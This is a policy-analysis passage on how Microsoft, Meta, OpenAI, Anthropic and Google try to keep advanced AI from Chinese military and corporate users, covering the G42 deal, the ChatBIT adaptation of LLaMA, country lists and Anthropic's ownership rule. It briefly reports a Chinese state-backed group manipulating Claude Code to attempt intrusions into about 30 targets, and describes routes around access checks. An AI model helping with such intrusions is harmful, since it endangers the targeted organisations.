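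US Defense Department contractors test the data centres for weaknesses that China could exploit, according to the same Semafor report. CSIS's researchers toured a 21-megawatt site and saw security that looked normal for a commercial data centre. They could not verify everything G42 told them, and they doubted that commercial standards, which are mostly meant to stop criminals, would keep out a state's intelligence service. CSIS disclosed that the UAE government paid some of the delegation's travel costs.

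Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it doesn't have to rely on Emirati courts. It said it could seize G42's assets in many countries. Microsoft is in a stronger position than a company usually is when suing a foreign government, because G42 has investments abroad and an arbitrator can treat it as a business.

### The objections and the answer

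Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May 2024 that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing. Microsoft says it consulted members of both parties while drafting the agreement and changed it in response, though these consultations would not replace a briefing from the government.

In July McCaul and John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher, wrote to the White House (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They asked for an intelligence assessment of G42's links to the Chinese Communist Party and army before any technology was transferred, and for much stronger safeguards in the second phase than in the first. They noted that the UAE's president had just visited Beijing and had reportedly discussed cooperation on AI.

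Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, defended the deal, saying that working with Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei was "generally a positive development" (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft executives told CSIS that Chinese companies would otherwise have taken the business, and that once G42 had built its systems on American technology, the cost of switching would keep it from leaving.

The first of these arguments has some support. Huawei was already a supplier, and it was using Washington's slow chip approvals to win back Emirati officials, according to a Microsoft representative. CSIS doubted that the cost of switching would be much of an obstacle, because a company with G42's money can hire engineers to move its systems, and G42 was already buying from several chip makers. Emirati officials also said they were willing to drop Chinese AI because American AI was better, a reason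 that would weaken if Chinese AI caught up.

The engagement argument is best limited to G42 itself, which wanted Nvidia's chips enough to remove Huawei's equipment. The UAE as a whole kept its ties with China. One senior strategist told CSIS that a complete break was "anathema" to policymakers, and the Emirati air force trained with China's in Xinjiang in the same month as the lawmakers' letter.

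### Chips and spending since 2024

The second phase began with AI chips for a facility that, according to CSIS, Microsoft operates. In December 2024, Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) reported that the United States had approved their export. The next month, Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, urged Commerce to include strict red lines in its coming export rule against doing business with companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party.

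In November 2025 Microsoft put its total UAE spending from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion. The $1.5 billion stake in G42, which drew the attention of Congress, was about a tenth of that. Microsoft expected to have spent just over $7.3 billion by the end of 2025, made up of the stake, more than $4.6 billion for data centres and more than $1.2 billion in running costs. It planned to spend over $7.9 billion from 2026 to 2029.

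Under the Biden administration's licences, Microsoft accumulated chips equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older model used as a unit of measurement. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400, bringing the total to 81,900, nearly four times the earlier amount. The newly licensed chips are GB300s, each of which does the work of several A100s, so Microsoft would be shipping far fewer than 60,400 physical chips. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) noted that the shipments went ahead although President Trump had said that such chips would not leave the United States.

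Microsoft said it was using the chips in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. If the models run on those chips, copies of some American companies' weights are already in the country.

A Microsoft executive called the company's licence a "first step" towards chips for G42 itself, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*. Within weeks, the United States approved G42's own imports of advanced chips, partly for a computing complex that will serve OpenAI, according to *Washington bets on UAE as its advanced AI outpost* (Njaaga, 2025). In January 2026 the UAE signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a US State Department initiative on economic security, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

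These approvals show that two administrations were satisfied enough to continue, but they do not prove that G42 kept its promises, because Washington also had diplomatic and commercial reasons to approve the chips. Microsoft says it has built a strong compliance system based on auditing standards, but it gave no audit results in its November 2025 statement.

### What the contract can enforce

Microsoft has almost 1,000 staff in the UAE. They must obey Emirati law, and an arbitration clause would not let an engineer in Abu Dhabi refuse a demand from the security services. Microsoft could shut off accounts and updates from abroad, much as it cut off an Israeli military unit's services in 2025. That would stop a customer from using Azure, but it would not retrieve weights that someone had already copied.

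Financial penalties are a poor remedy for secret copying because Microsoft has to discover it first, so better auditing would help more than a larger fine. Suppose, hypothetically, that G42 could gain $500 million by secretly giving a Chinese partner access, and that Microsoft had a one in ten chance of discovering it. A penalty would outweigh the expected gain only if it exceeded $5 billion, more than three times Microsoft's investment. If the chance of discovery were one in two, a penalty of just over $1 billion would be enough.

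Microsoft also has reasons not to look too hard for breaches. It owns part of G42, so a large penalty on G42 would reduce the value of its stake, and a public dispute would endanger its other business in the UAE. But it could lose its export licences if it hid a breach from the Commerce Department.

The most effective conditions were those that G42 had to meet before it received any technology. Microsoft could withhold it until G42 removed its Huawei equipment, and its staff could see that the equipment was gone. G42's promises about surveillance and customers are weaker because G42 has to keep them for years, and Microsoft mostly can't see whether it does.

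The Americans have more power over G42 through future chip supplies than through damages for breach of contract. CSIS learned that G42 and Khazna were building three data centres for Microsoft with room for at least 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By the measure US export rules use, an H100 counts as roughly three A100s, so the licences up to September 2025 would fill at most about a third of that space. The Commerce Department can refuse to license the rest without proving a breach to an arbitrator. However, this power belongs to the US government, and Microsoft can't use it on its own. It also shrinks with each shipment, and because G42 imports some chips directly, Microsoft no longer controls all of G42's access to the hardware.

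## Meta's Llama and the Chinese military

Microsoft could withhold its technology until G42 had removed Huawei's equipment. Meta has no such leverage over Llama users, because it lets people download the models' weights for free. Its licence forbids military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model. Within days, Meta made an exception to the ban for US national security agencies and some of their allies.

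### The ban on military use

Meta announced the first Llama model, then spelled LLaMA, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, but about a week later someone posted a copy online that anyone could download. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to nearly everyone, including businesses.

Meta has banned military use of its Llama models since the first release, when the *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited use for "military purposes" or surveillance. For Llama 2, Meta moved the ban into the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forms part of the license terms and rules out "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The policy drops the general ban on surveillance and instead forbids collecting sensitive personal information without the rights and consents that the law requires.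 A police force acting under its own country's surveillance law could argue that it complies.

A company whose products have more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. This rule affects rival technology firms rather than armies.

### What the Chinese researchers built

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a chatbot called ChatBIT, which six researchers had presented in a Chinese defence journal that June. Three worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University and two at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body.

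*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to build a model for open-source intelligence, which means information gathered from public sources. The researchers thought existing models made up too many facts for this work. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, which means they trained it further on a narrower subject.

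Reuters at first called the base model Llama 2 but dated it to February 2023. Llama 2 came out a few months after the original, as SiliconANGLE (2024) noted, and the researchers name LLaMA-13B, so they almost certainly used the first generation. Meta had tried to reserve that model for approved researchers, under a licence that prohibited military use. It is unclear from the press reports whether the researchers had Meta's approval or used a leaked copy.

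The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that American academics had also made from LLaMA-13B. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on all four measures. The measures, called BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so a fluent false answer can score well. ChatBIT's lead is also unsurprising because the questions were about military matters and, unlike Vicuna-13B, it was trained on military conversations.

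Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* put ChatBIT at around 90% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4. The figure comes from a claim by Vicuna's developers that their model had about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, as judged by GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues tested ChatBIT against Vicuna, not against any OpenAI model.

No public evidence shows that the Chinese army has used ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang report that the researchers did not say whether it was in service, and that neither the researchers nor China's Defence Ministry answered Reuters' questions. The paper mentions strategic planning and command decisions only as uses to explore later. Armies don't usually publish articles about systems they depend on, so the lack of public confirmation is weak evidence either way.

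ChatBIT was not the only example. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, went through several other Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute:

- Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming enemy radar in a simulation, while a second AI system made the split-second adjustments. The combination raised the simulation's score by about 25 to 31%.
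- Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a state arms maker under US sanctions, studied Llama 2 as a way to control the simulated troops in military exercises.
- Authors writing on policing, including in the city of Yueqing, looked at using such models to summarise incident reports and sort through crime records and social media posts.

Cheung calls these models "deployed" in one heading, but the text beneath it describes only studies and a simulation. Cheung's account and the Reuters report, published on the same day, are not fully independent, because Cheung also told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence of the army's experts systematically trying to use open models. The papers do show that several Chinese defence institutions considered Llama worth working with.

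### Meta's reply

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned ChatBIT's significance, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (word fragments) used to train most large models.

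Pineau was probably right that ChatBIT was unimpressive, but her comparison omits Meta's contribution. Meta had already trained LLaMA-13B on about a trillion tokens, so the Chinese researchers only had to adapt it for military use. Cheung describes a common shortcut, called LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers alongside it. People want open weights mainly because models like Llama are cheap to adapt, and this helps an army as much as a start-up.

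### Permission for allied governments

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta said it was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), which did not mention ChatBIT. Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its AI systems and Oracle was using it for aircraft maintenance documents, so Meta must have planned the change before the Reuters report, although the report may have affected the timing.

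Clegg referred to America's "closest allies" without naming any. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* cited a Bloomberg report that four other governments would get similar access. Meta confirmed those four in September 2025, when its chief global affairs officer announced a longer list of governments. Kaplan (2025) sets out the permissions in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*.

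| When Meta gave permission | Who may use Llama for defence and national security |
| --- | --- |
| November 2024 | US agencies and their contractors |
| Late 2024 | Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and their contractors |
| September 2025 | France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea; NATO and European Union institutions |

The list has ten countries, including the United States. It also includes NATO as an organisation but does not name every member. Poland, for example, is not named, and neither are Israel and Ukraine, which are outside NATO. Meta said it would consider adding countries "in consultation with the US government". Consulting was Meta's choice, since it had the right to waive a term of its own licence.

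Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for models released in April 2025, still prohibits military use and espionage, so the permissions are exceptions to the ban. Agencies of other governments can request exceptions through an email address in Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, and Meta decides case by case.

These permissions matter only to people who would otherwise have obeyed the ban. Lockheed Martin's lawyers read licences, and a court could order the company to pay damages for a breach. Until November 2024, the ban therefore restricted America's defence contractors more than it did the Chinese army.

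### Why Meta could not refuse

The Academy of Military Science was never Meta's customer, so Meta could not refuse it a sale or cut off its access. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) grants free use worldwide, and a user accepts it by clicking a button or by using the model. Users also pass copies to one another. Meta says it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model produces.

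Meta would have struggled to enforce its ban against the makers of ChatBIT. It would first have had to find out about them, and in this case the evidence came from a paper they chose to publish. It could then have told them that their licence had ended. The Llama 4 terms require a user to delete the model at that point, but Meta cannot check whether they have. Its remaining option would have been to sue in California, where the licence requires disputes to be heard. A judgment there would have had little effect in Beijing, because Chinese courts would have to enforce it against their own army. Damages would be hard to calculate because Meta gives the model away. It is also unsettled whether weights, which a computer produces during training, qualify for copyright.

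Export controls would not have helped much either, because US rules largely exempt software and technology that a company has published. Even the Biden administration's short-lived rule on model weights did not cover open-weight models.

When Meta decides whether to release a model, it is therefore deciding for every foreign army at once, because it can't publish the model and keep it from one country. It also can't take back a model it has already published. The ChatBIT paper appeared about sixteen months after LLaMA, and by then Meta had released two further generations that the same researchers could have downloaded.

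### Whether the release helped China

Cheung calls the licence terms "paper tigers" and wants stronger oversight of open models. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, makes a similar point about enforcement, noting that users can modify a released model for purposes its maker never intended. The critics are clearly right that the ban did not work, but it is harder to show that the Chinese army gained much as a result.

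Clegg's defence was that China was investing heavily in its own open models, and that one global standard for open AI would probably emerge "whether the United States engages or not", as happened with the operating systems Linux and Android. He thought it better for the world to build on American models.

The claim about Chinese investment was weaker in 2024 than it is now. China already had capable open models, yet researchers at AVIC, NORINCO and the Academy of Military Science all worked with Llama. They may have picked it because it was familiar and well documented, but it evidently saved them some trouble. By 2026, the Chinese military no longer needed an American model for writing code. The news site Arab48 reported that Meta's newest open model scored 76.4 on one programming test and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 85. Those figures come from Meta's own results, and Meta's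 model did better than Kimi K3 on a test of how well models choose and use software tools.

William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, offered a broader version of this defence. He told Reuters that Chinese and American scientists work together so closely that he did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar". This is a good reason to doubt that keeping Llama closed would have stopped Chinese military AI, but the release could still have been harmful, because delaying that work by a year or two can be worthwhile.

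The claim about standards has more to do with commerce and influence than with security. If French and Japanese ministries build on Llama, American firms will find it easier to sell them related services, and the ministries will depend less on Chinese suppliers. But a standard that anyone can copy gives its author little control over how others use it. In the case of Android, Clegg's own example, Huawei lost Google's apps when US restrictions cut it off from Google in 2019, but it kept using Android's open code. ChatBIT was also built on the American standard, and its makers ignored the values that Clegg hoped would come with it.

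### Meta's models in 2026

Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark in April 2026 and at first did not release the new model's weights. It cited safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller open-weight model that runs on a single personal computer. For two months Meta had a strong closed model and a weaker open one.

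Meta has since moved that dividing line to a higher level of capability. In October 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of weights for a version of Muse Spark itself. This version runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so an army would not need a data centre or export-controlled chips to use it. Arab48 reports that Meta's strongest models, called Muse Wonder, remain available only through its API.

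Glimmer's licence is a bigger change than its size. Meta released the model under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026), a standard open-source licence that does not restrict who may use the software or what for. The Open Source Initiative had long objected to Llama's terms because they restricted both (*Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*). Under the new licence, the Polish army needs no exception from Meta to use Glimmer, and the Chinese army could build another ChatBIT with it without breaking the licence.

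Meta's public reasons for keeping some models closed do not single out foreign armies. According to Fortune (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make it unsafe to open a model. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave Muse Spark extra safety training and checked it against the company's safety framework before opening it. Zuckerberg mostly discusses China as a competitor. In an essay quoted in Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), he argued against restricting foreign open models and for making American ones the best in the world. Meta also dropped the military ban from Glimmer while holding back its strongest models, which would be odd if it were holding them back mainly to keep them from the Chinese army.

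## Country lists and Anthropic's ownership rule

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can try to block particular countries, which Meta cannot do with Llama. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use supported-country lists to do this, and Anthropic also applies the ownership rule it announced in September 2025. Most of the dispute about these rules concerns Chinese companies rather than Chinese ministries, because the companies are the ones trying to buy.

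### How a supported-country list works

A company that lists the countries it supports excludes everywhere else without having to explain why. In June 2024 OpenAI's list had 188 countries and regions, according to Yicai's *OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China*, but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao. It also left out Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The list binds customers through their contracts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers and their users to follow its policy on supported regions. A French firm that builds a tutoring app on Claude would break its contract by serving pupils in Shanghai. Anthropic can ask a customer to prove its identity. It can also suspend an account if it "reasonably believes" that the customer has broken the rules, and it owes nothing for the customer's losses. A separate clause covers sanctions and export controls, so the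 list can exclude places where American law would allow a sale.

To enforce the list, a company has to work out where its users are. At sign-up it can ask for a phone number, whose prefix shows which country issued it. Anthropic also checks the billing address of the user's payment card and the country the card comes from. The user's network address shows roughly where they are, unless they use a VPN, which makes traffic appear to come from somewhere else. A British tourist in Beijing passes the phone and payment checks but fails the location check, since Anthropic requires users to be physically in a supported region. An engineer who lives in Beijing might pass all three with a VPN, a foreign card and a foreign number.

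Anthropic tightened its checks in April 2026 by asking some users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. Organisations must supply a legal name, address and business registration number, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. TechNode's *Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access* (2026) called the checks a heavy blow for Chinese users.

Location is harder to check for an API customer, whose own users the AI company never sees. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received a warning from OpenAI in 2024 and could not tell which of several projects had broken the rule. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support staff said the traffic came from China or Hong Kong. The apparent cause was a small program on Cloudflare, which runs customers' code on servers around the world. The program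 accounted for about 5% of the developer's traffic.

### OpenAI's block of July 2024

That warning was part of a wider crackdown. China had never been on OpenAI's list, and the Chinese government blocked ChatGPT, but Chinese developers had been reaching OpenAI's models through the API. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers to say that it would take extra steps to block API traffic from unsupported regions. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gives the start date as 9 July.

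OpenAI gave no specific reason for the block, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Chinese competitors Alibaba and Zhipu AI, a Tencent-backed laboratory, immediately posted notices encouraging developers to switch to their models.

### Microsoft's separate terms

The block did not cover OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft said nothing had changed for eligible customers in China, who would keep using models that ran outside the country (OODA Loop's *Microsoft Won't Follow OpenAI in Blocking China's Access to AI Models*). It said the same about Hong Kong, and remarked that OpenAI "makes its own decisions" as an independent company (South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*). In October 2024 Microsoft ended the service for individual developers in mainland China, citing regulatory requirements,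 but business customers kept it (Yicai's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*).

By 2026 these sales were a large business. ByteDance had generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years, mostly for OpenAI's models, according to Ford and Hawkins in *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*. It was on course to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and the payments company Ant Group also spent heavily. These details come from unnamed people, and Microsoft declined to comment. The growth is better documented, because the reporters saw a transcript of a July 2025 internal sales meeting. Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told staff that Azure's AI revenue was growing faster in China than in any other sales territory and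 had roughly tripled in a year.

Microsoft can do this because its partnership with OpenAI lets it set its own policy on selling GPT models in China. It sells there only to established companies and keeps the models out of Chinese data centres for fear of theft, so customers connect to data centres elsewhere, such as in Singapore. Automated monitoring is meant to stop customers from using the models to build competing products, but Ford and Hawkins report that Chinese customers get no closer scrutiny than anyone else. OpenAI has complained privately to Microsoft that it does too little to prevent copying.

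Together, OpenAI's list and Microsoft's policy bar a student in Chengdu from getting an account with either company, but let ByteDance, which trains its own models and has far more to offer the Chinese state, buy access to OpenAI's models on a scale of billions of words. Microsoft could correctly answer that a large company is easier to identify and has more to lose if it breaks a contract, but this only helps if Microsoft can detect the breach.

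### The text of Anthropic's rule

Before September 2025, a Chinese company could also get around Anthropic's list by using a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) was meant to close this gap. The Financial Times had pointed to a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. The rule took effect immediately and applies to both direct customers and those who use Claude through a cloud provider.

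In its announcement, Anthropic bans any company or organisation whose ownership structure subjects it to control from a place where Anthropic does not offer its products. This includes any firm more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in those places. Because the ban is based on control, a firm would probably still be banned if a Chinese company held only 45% of its shares but could appoint most of its directors.

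The word "headquartered" matters because the parent companies of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so a test based on incorporation would have missed them. But if the founders of a Chinese start-up move its head office to Singapore, no company based in China owns it, and Anthropic would have to argue that someone still controls it from China.

Read literally, the majority test also covers only firms owned by other companies. It misses a firm that a Chinese provincial government or a private individual owns directly, but the rule's wider ground covers such a firm if its owner controls it from China. The country list already excludes organizations inside China, such as the think tank that Anthropic denied access to its Mythos model in 2026, so Anthropic does not need the ownership rule to turn them away.

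China is the only country named in Anthropic's announcement. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would also apply to Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*. As written, the rule covers companies controlled from any place missing from Anthropic's list, whether or not the United States treats that place as an adversary.

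Anthropic's main reason for the rule is that Chinese companies can be legally compelled to comply with demands, including demands for their data. It argues that they would find these demands hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff want. A subsidiary could therefore use Claude to build something that ends up serving a hostile army or intelligence service. Anthropic also worries about distillation, and about Chinese companies using what they learn to compete with US and allied technology firms.

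The announcement gives no example of a subsidiary passing anything to the Chinese army. The concern is still reasonable, because the researchers who adapted Llama show that Chinese military institutes use American models when they can get them. But those researchers did not need a subsidiary in Singapore to get Llama.

### A worked example

Suppose a company headquartered in Shanghai owns 70% of a Singaporean holding company, which owns 60% of a Singapore software firm. Singaporean investors own the rest of both. Whether the Shanghai company "indirectly" owns more than half of the software firm depends on the method of calculation. Multiplying the two stakes gives 42%, while attributing the holding company's whole stake to its majority owner gives 60%.

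One method multiplies the stakes along the chain (0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42). This gives the Shanghai company a 42% economic interest in the software firm, which is below the rule's threshold. It would receive 42 cents of each dollar of the firm's profit if both companies paid out all their profits.

The other method is based on control. The Shanghai company has 70% of the votes in the holding company, so it can decide how the holding company votes its 60% stake in the software firm. It therefore effectively controls the whole 60%, which is over the limit.

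Neither the announcement nor the commercial terms give a method for counting indirect stakes, so it is unclear which figure applies. The closest legal model is the Treasury Department's sanctions guidance, which uses the same phrase, "directly or indirectly", and counts indirect stakes according to control. Its threshold is 50% or more, slightly lower than Anthropic's. A lawyer used to sanctions work would probably read Anthropic's rule the same way, but Anthropic does not have to.

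Under the wider ground, the ownership calculation hardly matters in this example. The Shanghai company can replace the software firm's directors through the holding company, so the firm's ownership subjects it to control from China, and Anthropic could refuse it whether the result is 42% or 60%.

How ownership is counted matters more in a different structure. Suppose the Shanghai company owns 40% of the software firm directly and 40% of the holding company that owns the other 60%. A single Singaporean investor owns the rest of the holding company.

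| Who owns the Singapore firm | Chinese share by multiplying | Chinese share by following control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holding company owns 60%; the Shanghai company owns 70% of the holding company | 42% | 60% |
| The Shanghai company owns 40% directly; a holding company owns 60%, and the Shanghai company owns 40% of that | 64% | 40% |

In the second row, the Shanghai company receives most of the profits, but the Singaporean investor controls the holding company and, through it, the software firm. The wider ground does not obviously apply, so the software firm's access to Claude could depend on a method of counting ownership that the announcement does not specify.

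It is also unclear whether stakes held by unrelated owners are added together. Three unrelated Chinese companies with 20% each would together own 60% of a firm, but none would control it alone. The Treasury adds such stakes together, and Anthropic's use of the plural "companies" suggests that Anthropic would too.

Anthropic would also have to find out who the owners are. The registration number it requests from organisations identifies the firm but not its shareholders. Some countries let anyone look up shareholders in a public register. In others, including some where holding companies are often set up, the information is private, and Anthropic would have to rely on what the customer says.

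### What the rule cost and how Chinese-owned firms responded

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. The executive also expected some of that business to go to competitors. Anthropic said the same week that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. A loss of $250 million a year, for example, would have been about 5% of that. The loss figure is the company's own estimate, and nobody outside it has checked it.

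Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked for international firms in China for 15 years, told AFP that Anthropic's ownership rule was the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. He thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest, because Chinese groups were already choosing locally developed AI. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the announcement but opposed the "politicisation" of technology and trade.

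Many Chinese firms kept using Claude. In April 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic had quietly flourished in China because large technology companies and start-ups got around its restrictions. In July the Financial Times reported how two of the largest, Ant and ByteDance, did so. Ant gave employees corporate accounts through its internal network, which is connected to its Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Five ByteDance employees said their company did not provide access but let engineers claim personal Claude subscriptions as expenses. Some companies also reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries' accounts on Microsoft's Azure, according to The Free Press Journal. Microsoft does not offer Anthropic's models in China, so these customers seem to have passed a location check that did not cover ownership.

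Ant told Bloomberg that it develops its own models and that its core products do not rely on outside ones. Both statements could be true even if its engineers use Claude to write code.

The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* reports that Alibaba, for its part, banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The ban followed reports that Claude Code contained hidden code that could flag users in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, called the code an experiment from March 2026 to stop account abuse and distillation, and said that stronger safeguards had since replaced it. Alibaba had a reasonable security objection, though it also sells a rival to Claude.

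### Distillation as a reason to refuse customers

Anthropic's terms forbid every customer, Chinese or not, to train competing models on Claude's answers. To enforce this, Anthropic has to distinguish a laboratory collecting training data from, say, a company processing insurance claims, though both may send many requests for ordinary reasoning and code. The ownership rule lets Anthropic refuse the customers it worries about most without proving anything about their requests.

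An ownership test also applies to firms with no interest in distillation. But the Chinese firms with the largest budgets for American models, including ByteDance, Tencent, Meituan and Ant, all train their own models, so it is plausible that some answers will end up in a training set. Ford and Hawkins note that no seller can completely prevent this.

In 2026 Anthropic accused four Chinese companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. In a letter to US senators, it alleged that a large campaign linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used fake accounts. OpenAI has made similar accusations against Chinese laboratories, according to Fortune (2026). The evidence comes mostly from the accusing companies, and Anthropic was arguing for stricter export controls at the time. Still, Anthropic can see its own traffic, and fabricating an accusation to senators would be a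 considerable risk.

If the accusation is true, it is evidence against the ownership rule's effectiveness as a defence. The campaign took place about nine months after the rule came in, and fake accounts do not reveal who owns the company behind them. The rule can still make distillation harder. A laboratory with an ordinary corporate contract can send requests in bulk under its own name, but one that relies on fake accounts has to keep replacing them as Anthropic closes them.

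### The criticisms and the replies

The most sympathetic victims are small private firms. A Beijing start-up founder told The Information that he lost access to Claude Code in the week Anthropic's ID checks began, though he did not know whether the checks were the cause. Nothing suggests that he works for the Chinese state. Anthropic argues that Chinese law could compel him to help the state whatever his intentions. This is a serious argument about a company that holds sensitive data or builds tools for the police, but it is much weaker for a firm making a photo app, whose use of Claude would give an intelligence service nothing it could not get elsewhere. The argument also applies to some companies that the ownership rule does not cover, such as a German carmaker whose factories in China expose it to pressure from Beijing.

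Critics say refusals push customers towards Chinese models. That clearly happened to some extent in 2024, when OpenAI's competitors in China advertised to developers it had cut off. But the same founder replaced Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, an American product whose maker also bans users in China, so in the short run Anthropic's rule may mostly have moved business to OpenAI and Microsoft. The criticism is stronger over a longer period, because Chinese models are now good enough to be a real alternative. Fortune put DeepSeek's V4 at about the level of American models released in February and March 2026. When the gap is only a few months, a refusal denies the customer little and gives a Chinese laboratory a paying user.

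Critics can also point to a commercial motive. Dario Amodei had publicly called for technology sanctions on China before the rule, particularly after DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese laboratories, and its announcement lists competition with American firms among its concerns. But a company that only wanted money would probably not have given up hundreds of millions of dollars up front, especially when the same customers could still get OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Anthropic probably had both commercial and security motives, because distillation threatens both its business and security.

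The strongest criticism of the rule is that it can be evaded. Ten months after it was announced, two of China's largest technology groups had employees using Claude. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), drawing on Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, reports that in September 2025, the month of the announcement, Anthropic also concluded that a Chinese state-backed group had manipulated Claude Code to try to break into about 30 targets. The rule is ultimately meant to keep such hackers away from Claude, and they have no reason to sign up under their own names. Anthropic admits in the filing that its compliance measures have not always worked and that third parties have got around its controls.

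Anthropic replies that it keeps improving its detection. It looks for signs such as a computer's time zone, and it acts against services that relay requests through overseas accounts. Better detection will not stop every engineer with a VPN, but it makes it riskier for a large organisation to depend on Claude. ByteDance's engineers can write code with personal subscriptions, but the company could hardly run a public product on accounts that Anthropic might close the next day. A Chinese ministry would have the same problem. The rule therefore does more to prevent open, large-scale dependence on Claude than occasional use, including use by spies.

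Enforcement also burdens people with no connection to China. Anthropic now requires some of these customers to show a passport and a selfie to a contractor called Persona, because a check aimed only at Chinese users would not catch those who pretend to be from elsewhere.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google still rely mainly on location. OpenAI bans customers in the same adversary countries as Anthropic but did not require ID checks as of April 2026, according to The Information. Google's list of regions for its Gemini API also omits mainland China. In July 2026 Anthropic described itself as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to companies under Chinese control, including subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with Microsoft's sales and with the fact that neither OpenAI nor Google has announced an ownership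 rule.

| Seller | Customers in mainland China | Chinese-owned firms elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Refuses | Refuses if Chinese companies own more than half or control the firm |
| OpenAI, selling directly | Refuses | No known ownership rule |
| Microsoft, selling OpenAI's models | Sells to established companies, from servers abroad | Sells |
| Google, selling Gemini through its API | Refuses | No known ownership rule |

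Resellers have weakened Google's and Anthropic's country lists as well as OpenAI's. The Information reported that programmers in China could use Google's and Anthropic's models through Cursor, an American coding tool, until Cursor blocked access.

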